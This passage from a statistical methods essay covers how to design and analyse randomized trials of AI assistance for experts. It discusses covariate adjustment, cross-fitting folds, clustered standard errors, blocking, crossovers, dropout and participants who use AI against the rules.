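One registered trial might use a more elaborate adjustment. It assigns whole classrooms in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, to mathematics teaching supported by Google's Gemini model, and it tests students before and after. The trial's *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)* is "intentionally high-level" and leaves the auxiliary covariates and tuning parameters open, since these may change after checks on data quality. The mention of tuning parameters suggests a penalized regression or a machine-learning model. The students' earlier mathematics scores are an excellent covariate, and the plan could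 name them as the only one with little loss of precision. As the plan stands, an analyst could choose the other covariates after seeing the effects, and readers could not tell.

The 33 guidelines of Kelly and colleagues are stricter about such freedom. Unlike the interview study, they treat statistical conclusions as a separate area of validity, where small samples and noisy measures are threats too. They also require sensitivity analyses. Becker and colleagues ran thorough ones, using four alternative estimators and several kinds of standard error, and the slowdown remained under every estimator.

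METR's estimate is 2.2 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.03), so it would not meet the guidelines' threshold of 0.005 for novel claims. With the same standard error, the slowdown would have had to be 25% to meet it. For a slowdown of 19% to meet it, the trial would have needed about 400 tasks, even with the forecast in the model. Zhang and colleagues' result easily meets the threshold.

Active Site registered the trial before it began, and registered the statistical analysis plan after the trial started but before anyone unblinded the data. That was early enough for the FDA's standard but too late for the guidelines' verification level.

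The timing matters in this trial because the team changed its test between the two registrations. The original registration specified a z-test for two proportions, which is unreliable when successes are rare, and the later plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test. The team made this change without knowing which arm had done better. For cell culture, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059, just above the team's 5% threshold, while a z-test on the same counts would give about 0.04, which is below it.

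## Do the guarantees hold with repeated tasks, dropouts and few experts?

The proof behind cross-fitting assumes that each expert supplies one score, that the team knows each expert's chance of getting the AI, and that nobody drops out. Trials of experts often break at least one of these assumptions. Repeated tasks and blocked designs cause little problem if the folds and the standard error match how the trial assigned the AI. Missing scores weaken the guarantee, and no prediction model can correct for a control group that uses AI anyway.

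### Sixteen experts with fifteen tasks each

Suppose 16 experts do 15 tasks each, about the size of METR's first trial. The 240 scores have the usual standard deviation of 20 points within each arm. Skilled experts do well on most tasks, so two scores from the same expert have a correlation of, say, 0.3.

How much these scores reveal about the AI depends on what the lottery assigns. To get the squared standard error, take the value for 240 independent scores and multiply it by the design effect,

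$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_Y\,\rho_T,$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per expert, $\rho_Y$ is the correlation between two scores from one expert, and $\rho_T$ is the correlation between her assignments on two tasks. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, give a version with $m$ in place of $m-1$, which is almost the same for large groups.

| How the trial assigns the AI | $\rho_T$ | Design effect | Standard error (points) |
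|---|---|---|---|
| By expert, eight in each arm | 1 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| By a coin flip for each task | 0 | 1 | 2.6 |
| By task, with about half of each expert's tasks in each condition | −1/14 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

If the lottery assigns experts to conditions, the AI arm's average depends heavily on which eight people are in it, and the 240 scores carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this would report a standard error of about 2.5 points instead of 5.9, and the 95% interval would contain the true effect only about 60% of the time. If the lottery assigns tasks to conditions, each expert works in both, so differences in skill between experts largely cancel out.

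The smaller standard errors apply only to these 16 experts. If the AI's effect varies between experts with a standard deviation of 8 points, generalizing to a larger group of experts adds 64/16 = 4 to the squared standard error, raising the standard error from 2.2 points to 2.9. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) makes the same distinction. It finds that standard errors for the people observed need no clustering if the lottery assigned individual observations, but standard errors for the wider population need it whenever effects or outcomes are clustered. Effects may well vary in practice. In METR's second study, TFD estimated a speedup of 7% on average and 25% for the developer who gained most.

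Abadie, Athey and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers decide whether to cluster standard errors based on how they sampled people and assigned the treatment, not on whether clustering changes the standard error. In one of their simulations, the treatment helped in half of the clusters and did harm in the other half. The sample included every cluster, and the lottery assigned treatment to individuals rather than whole clusters, so the ordinary standard errors were right and the clustered ones were much too large.

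### Standard errors from a handful of people

To cluster by expert, the analyst averages each expert's 15 AIPW contributions and computes the standard error from the spread of the 16 averages. *Causal Inference in Randomized Trials with Partial Clustering* (2024) applies this approach to trials in which only some participants belong to groups.

With so few averages, the normal distribution gives intervals that are too narrow. When the lottery assigns experts, a t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom widens the interval from ±11.5 points to ±12.6. Even with 240 scores, the trial could detect an effect only if the AI changed scores by almost 13 points.

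*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that there is no safe minimum number of clusters. The usual methods can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters but unreliable with 200 very unequal ones. They perform worst when one cluster is much larger than the rest or when very few clusters are treated. With a single treated cluster, the usual standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five, because the regression fits that cluster's average exactly.

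The jackknife holds up better. It drops one expert at a time and records how the estimate changes:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(\hat\tau_{(-g)}-\hat\tau)^2,$$

where $G$ is the number of experts and $\hat\tau_{(-g)}$ is the estimate without expert $g$. In simulations, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) finds far fewer false positives with the jackknife than with the usual formula when one arm has few clusters. An uplift team can also run a permutation test. There are 12,870 ways to put eight of 16 experts in the AI arm, so a computer can check them all, and the test of no effect on anybody is exact.

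For covariates that describe people, the sample size is the number of experts, 16. ANCOVA with five such covariates multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1.6, so together they must explain about 38% of the variance between experts' averages to offset that increase. One pre-test that correlates at 0.6 with those averages would lower the standard error from 5.9 to about 4.9.

If experts complete different numbers of tasks, the team also has to decide whether to average over experts or over tasks. Suppose fast experts do 25 tasks each and gain 2 points, while an equal number of slow experts do five each and gain 10. The effect is 6 points for the average expert and 3.3 for the average task. *Model-assisted analyses of cluster-randomized experiments* (2021) shows that regressions on group averages and on group totals differ in this way. *Model-robust and efficient covariate adjustment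 for cluster-randomized experiments* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) develops machine-learning estimators for both kinds of effect, including when the treatment changes group sizes, as it would if the AI let people finish more tasks.

### Why each expert belongs in one fold

Suppose the analyst randomly splits the 240 rows into five folds, with three of each expert's tasks in every fold. When she holds out one fold, the training data still contain 12 scores from every expert. Forty covariates can uniquely identify each expert, so a flexible model can learn each expert's average score.

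If the lottery assigned experts, this brings back own-observation bias. An extreme model might predict an AI-arm expert's score with AI as the average of her 12 scores in the other folds. Her 15 residuals would then average exactly zero, however unusual she is. For control-arm experts, the same model has no scores with AI to learn from, so it predicts roughly the AI arm's average. The estimate is therefore close to the difference in means, with a true standard error of 5.9 points. But the formula gives 2.9 points, even with clustering by expert, because the residuals that should reflect this uncertainty average out to zero.

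Keeping all of each expert's data in the same fold prevents the problem. With four folds of four experts each, two from each arm, every model makes predictions only for experts whose data were not used to train it. Ahrens and colleagues recommend splitting by person for repeated measurements, and *ddml* (2023), which describes a software package for double machine learning, recommends assigning folds by cluster.

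Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, argue that this is unnecessary. They prove that ordinary random folds remove the relevant bias in large samples as long as clusters stay small. Fuhr and Papies (2024), in *Double Machine Learning meets Panel Data*, likewise found in simulations that dependence between folds hardly affected the estimates, but they did not study standard errors.

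The proof requires the model's predictions to settle on a fixed rule as the sample grows. A model that memorizes each expert's average never settles, because every new expert adds another average to memorize. The simulation of clustered data by Balkus and colleagues is also a weak test for an expert-randomized trial. Its treatment varied within clusters, and it compared random folds with a scheme that holds out blocks in two directions at once. With 16 experts who all do the same 15 tasks, holding out a quarter of the experts and a third of the tasks would leave only 120 of the 240 scores for training, while whole-expert folds would leave 180. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) describes the same loss of training data as a drawback of such two-way schemes.

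Splitting tasks into folds at random is safer when a separate coin flip decides whether each task is done with AI. An expert's scores on her other tasks then contain no information about the flip for the held-out task, so the model can validly learn her average from them, which can improve precision. This no longer holds if the trial fixes how many tasks she does with AI, because her other assignments then help predict the held-out one. Keeping all of an expert's tasks in the same fold works in both designs.

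### Blocks and pairs

In a blocked trial, the team sorts experts into blocks and randomizes separately within each one. The probability of getting the AI can then differ between blocks, so the AIPW formula must use each block's own probability, $\pi_b$.

Suppose 30 of 40 senior experts get the AI, but only 20 of 60 juniors do. Seniors average 65 points and juniors 50, and the AI has no effect. The AI arm averages 59 and the control arm 53, a 6-point difference due to confounding by seniority. If the estimator uses the correct assignment probabilities, with $\pi_b$ equal to 3/4 for seniors and 1/3 for juniors, the estimate is zero on average.

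Without covariates, the blocked estimate is a weighted average of the differences within blocks, with

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\sum_b\Big(\frac{n_b}{n}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{V_{b,\text{AI}}}{n_{b,\text{AI}}}+\frac{V_{b,\text{control}}}{n_{b,\text{control}}}\Big).$$

With covariates, the variances of the residuals replace the variances of the scores. If seniority accounts for part of the usual 20-point spread, the uneven lotteries give a standard error of 4.1 points, and splitting each block evenly would give 3.7. An analyst who ignored the evenly split blocks would report 4.0, which is safe but gives up the precision gained from blocking. *A Connection Between Covariate Adjustment and Stratified Randomization in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that a regression with an indicator for each block needs no special variance correction.

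The team should account for blocks when assigning people to folds, for the same reason that it should account for fixed arm sizes. *Asymptotic inference with flexible covariate adjustment under rerandomization and stratified rerandomization* (2024) splits people into folds separately within each combination of block and arm, and *Integrating Heterogeneous Information in Randomized Experiments* (2026) also ensures that every fold has data from each block and arm. With 100 experts, this limits the team to a few large blocks.

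Pairs are the smallest possible blocks. The two members of a pair are always in different arms, so if an expert's partner is in the training data, the partner's arm reveals hers. *The P-LOOP Estimator* (2019) therefore leaves out both members of a pair and predicts their scores from the remaining pairs.

The other trap concerns the standard error. Analysts often run a regression with an intercept for each pair and cluster by the unit that the lottery assigned. de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, show that the estimated variance is then half the true one, on average, if the treatment effect is constant. The pair's intercept forces its two residuals to be equal and opposite, so they are a single piece of information, and the formula counts them as two. The correct calculation uses the difference $D_k$ within each of the $K$ pairs:

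$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(D_k-\hat\tau)^2.$$

With 50 pairs and a true standard error of 3.2 points, the faulty version would report about 2.3.

### Crossovers and what people carry over

In a crossover, each expert works both with and without AI, so she serves as her own pair. The same formula applies, with $D_k$ as her average score with AI minus her average score without it. The design assumes that using AI on one task does not change how she does the next.

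Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which are easiest to see with numbers. Late in a trial, suppose an expert would score:

- 50 if she has never had the AI;
- 54 if she gets it now for the first time;
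- 58 if she has had it all along;
- 53 if she has had it all along but loses it for this task.

The global effect, 58 − 50 = 8 points, compares having the AI throughout with never having it. The immediate effect is 4 points, and the habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the AI, is another 4. The skilling effect is 3 points, because she learned something she keeps when the AI is gone. It would be negative if her skills had faded.

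If a coin flip decides whether an expert uses the AI on each task, every expert will have used it on about half of their earlier tasks. If half the exposure has half the effect, experts would score 56 with the AI and 51.5 without it. The trial's estimate would then be 4.5 points, although the global effect is 8. Adjusting for covariates cannot correct this difference, because both averages are accurate.

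Assigning whole experts to one arm recovers the global effect, but in the example it raises the standard error from about 2 points to almost 6. METR, which faces this choice in redesigning its study, expects that randomizing developers would ease the problem of withheld tasks but would lower power and deter more developers. Wang and Baiocchi propose a compromise in which some people always have the assistance, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. Their formal setting is a fixed algorithm that recommends a single decision, which excludes chatbots, but they argue that the same concepts apply.

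### When scores are missing

Random assignment balances the arms at the start of a trial, but dropout can unbalance them. Suppose that 30 of the 100 experts use AI heavily at work, 15 in each arm, and that they score 10 points higher than the others. The AI adds 6 points for everyone, which raises the average from 55 to 61. In the control arm, ten of the 15 heavy users quit because they are annoyed at having to work without AI. The remaining 40 control experts average 53.25, so comparing the finishers gives an estimated effect of 7.75 points instead of 6.

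An analyst can correct for this if she knows what drives dropout. Let $R_i$ be 1 if expert $i$ supplied a score, and let $\hat q_{1i}$ and $\hat q_{0i}$ be her estimated chances of doing so in the AI and control arms. Her AIPW contribution becomes

$$\psi_i=\hat Y_{1i}-\hat Y_{0i}+\frac{T_iR_i}{\pi\,\hat q_{1i}}(Y_i-\hat Y_{1i})-\frac{(1-T_i)R_i}{(1-\pi)\,\hat q_{0i}}(Y_i-\hat Y_{0i}).$$

Only a third of the heavy users in the control arm stayed, so each of their residuals now counts six times instead of twice. Putting this much weight on five people makes the estimate noisier.

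The team set $\pi$ but has to estimate $\hat q$. In each arm, the bias in the average score is roughly the average of

$$\Big(1-\frac{q}{\hat q}\Big)\times(\text{error in the predicted score}),$$

where $q$ is the true chance of staying. This is the product of errors from observational studies, with staying in the trial in place of choosing the treatment.

| Analysis of the control arm | Estimated average | Estimated effect |
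|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | 53.25 | 7.75 |
| Right outcome model, wrong dropout model | 55 | 6 |
| Wrong outcome model, right dropout model | 55 | 6 |
| Both models wrong | 54.6 | 6.4 |

In the last row, the outcome model predicts heavy users' scores 4 points too low, and the dropout model estimates their chance of staying at 50%. The bias is (1 − 0.33/0.5) × (−4), or −1.3 points, among heavy users. They make up 30% of the arm, so the bias for the whole arm is −0.4 points.

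With complete data, any outcome model works as long as its predictions converge as the sample grows. With dropout, the interval needs the same condition as in an observational study: the product of the outcome model's error and the dropout model's error must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* derives what this requires of lasso-type models of the outcome and the treatment, and the algebra is the same for dropout. Ignoring logarithms, the number of covariates that matter for the score times the number that matter for dropout must be small compared with $n$. A simple dropout process can therefore make up for a complicated outcome, and vice versa. But ten dropouts are very few for fitting even a simple dropout model.

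All of this assumes that, among people with the same covariates in the same arm, dropping out is unrelated to the scores they would have got. If the ten who quit were having a bad day and would have scored 8 points lower than the model predicts, the corrected control average is 1.6 points too high, and the data can't reveal the error. On a scale from 0 to 100, the effect could be anywhere between −1.6 and 18.4 points depending on the ten missing scores, before any sampling error.

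Good design protects against dropout better than a dropout model does. The team can pay participants to finish and collect partial work. It can also define the outcome so that everyone has one, for example by scoring unfinished tasks as zero. This changes the question to how much usable work people produce, but restores the full guarantee.

### Access and use

People choose whether to use the AI, so the difference between the arms estimates the effect of access to it, compared with whatever the control group does.

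Suppose the AI adds 6 points to the score of anyone who uses it. All 50 experts in the AI arm use it, and ten of the 50 controls use it against the rules. Those ten are weaker experts, who would have scored 45 without AI, while the other 40 controls score 57.5.

| Analysis | AI arm | Control arm | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 61 | 56.2 | 4.8 |
| Drop the ten rule-breakers | 61 | 57.5 | 3.5 |
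| Divide the effect of access by the difference in use | | | 4.8 / 0.8 = 6 |

Dropping controls who broke the rules by using AI makes the estimate worse, because it removes weaker experts from one arm only. Yet experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested removing rule-breakers, or offering an amnesty after the study and excluding those who confess. An amnesty is a good idea, but the team should use the answers to measure how many controls used AI and keep everyone in the analysis.

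Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in use gives the standard instrumental-variable estimate. This is the average effect on people who use the AI if they have access and otherwise don't. It assumes that access affects scores only through use and discourages nobody from using AI. The division also increases the standard error, from 4 points to 5 in this example, so the effect is no easier to detect. Adjusting for covariates can make the estimates of both differences more precise.

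Use is usually a matter of degree, since one expert may ask a single question and another may hand over the whole task. The effect of access is often more relevant to a decision about releasing a model. That effect is 4.8 points if one control in five would find another AI, and the trial report should state the share of controls who would do so.

### What adjustment leaves untouched

Covariates remove noise that existed before the lottery. They have no effect on errors that enter afterwards and differ between the arms.

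For example, if unblinded graders recognise AI-assisted work and give it 2 extra points, every estimator in this field will add those 2 points to the estimated effect. Adjustment makes the confidence interval less trustworthy in this case, because it narrows the interval around the wrong value. A 2-point bias lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 92% when the standard error is 4 points, and to 83% when it is 2 points.

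Help that passes between participants moves the estimate in the opposite direction. If AI users share tips that give the controls a quarter of the 6-point benefit, the estimate falls to 4.5 points. To limit this, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested staggered schedules, dispersed recruitment and restricted laptops. A team can also assign whole offices or classes to one arm, but precision then depends on the number of offices or classes.

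A model that changes mid-trial causes a different problem, because the trial then estimates an average across versions. If the AI adds 4 points before an update and 10 points after it, and half of the experts work in each period, the estimate is 7 points, which is the effect of neither version. Paskov and colleagues note that the comparison can remain fair if the change affects participants symmetrically. Running a separate lottery each week helps keep the change symmetric and lets the team report the two periods separately. Keeping the model version fixed throughout the trial avoids the problem.

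A team also cannot use covariates to estimate how much the AI would help experts who declined to take part. TFD made a rough allowance for the developers and tasks missing from METR's second study. When it assumed that half were missing and that the AI helped those more, its estimated speedup rose from 6% to 20%. TFD acknowledges that almost all of that increase comes from the assumption.

### Which problems matter most for experts

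Refusal and dropout are probably the most serious problems in trials of experts. As AI improves, professionals lose more by working without it, and those who gain most from it have the strongest reason to decline to take part, withhold tasks or quit. The resulting error can be larger than any reduction in error from adjustment, and researchers can rarely estimate its size from the data.

The next problem is controls who use AI anyway. It also grows as AI spreads, but the team can measure it and still report a valid estimate of the effect of access. The small number of independent experts is the most serious purely statistical limitation. A valid standard error accounts for it, though the resulting interval may be too wide to be of much use.

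Biased grading and changing models can do just as much damage, but they are easier to prevent. Graders can score answers in a common format without seeing which arm each came from, and the team can ask the provider for a fixed version of the model. The choice of folds is the easiest problem to solve. In a trial that randomizes experts, assigning folds by row can halve the reported standard error, and assigning them by expert instead takes one line of code.
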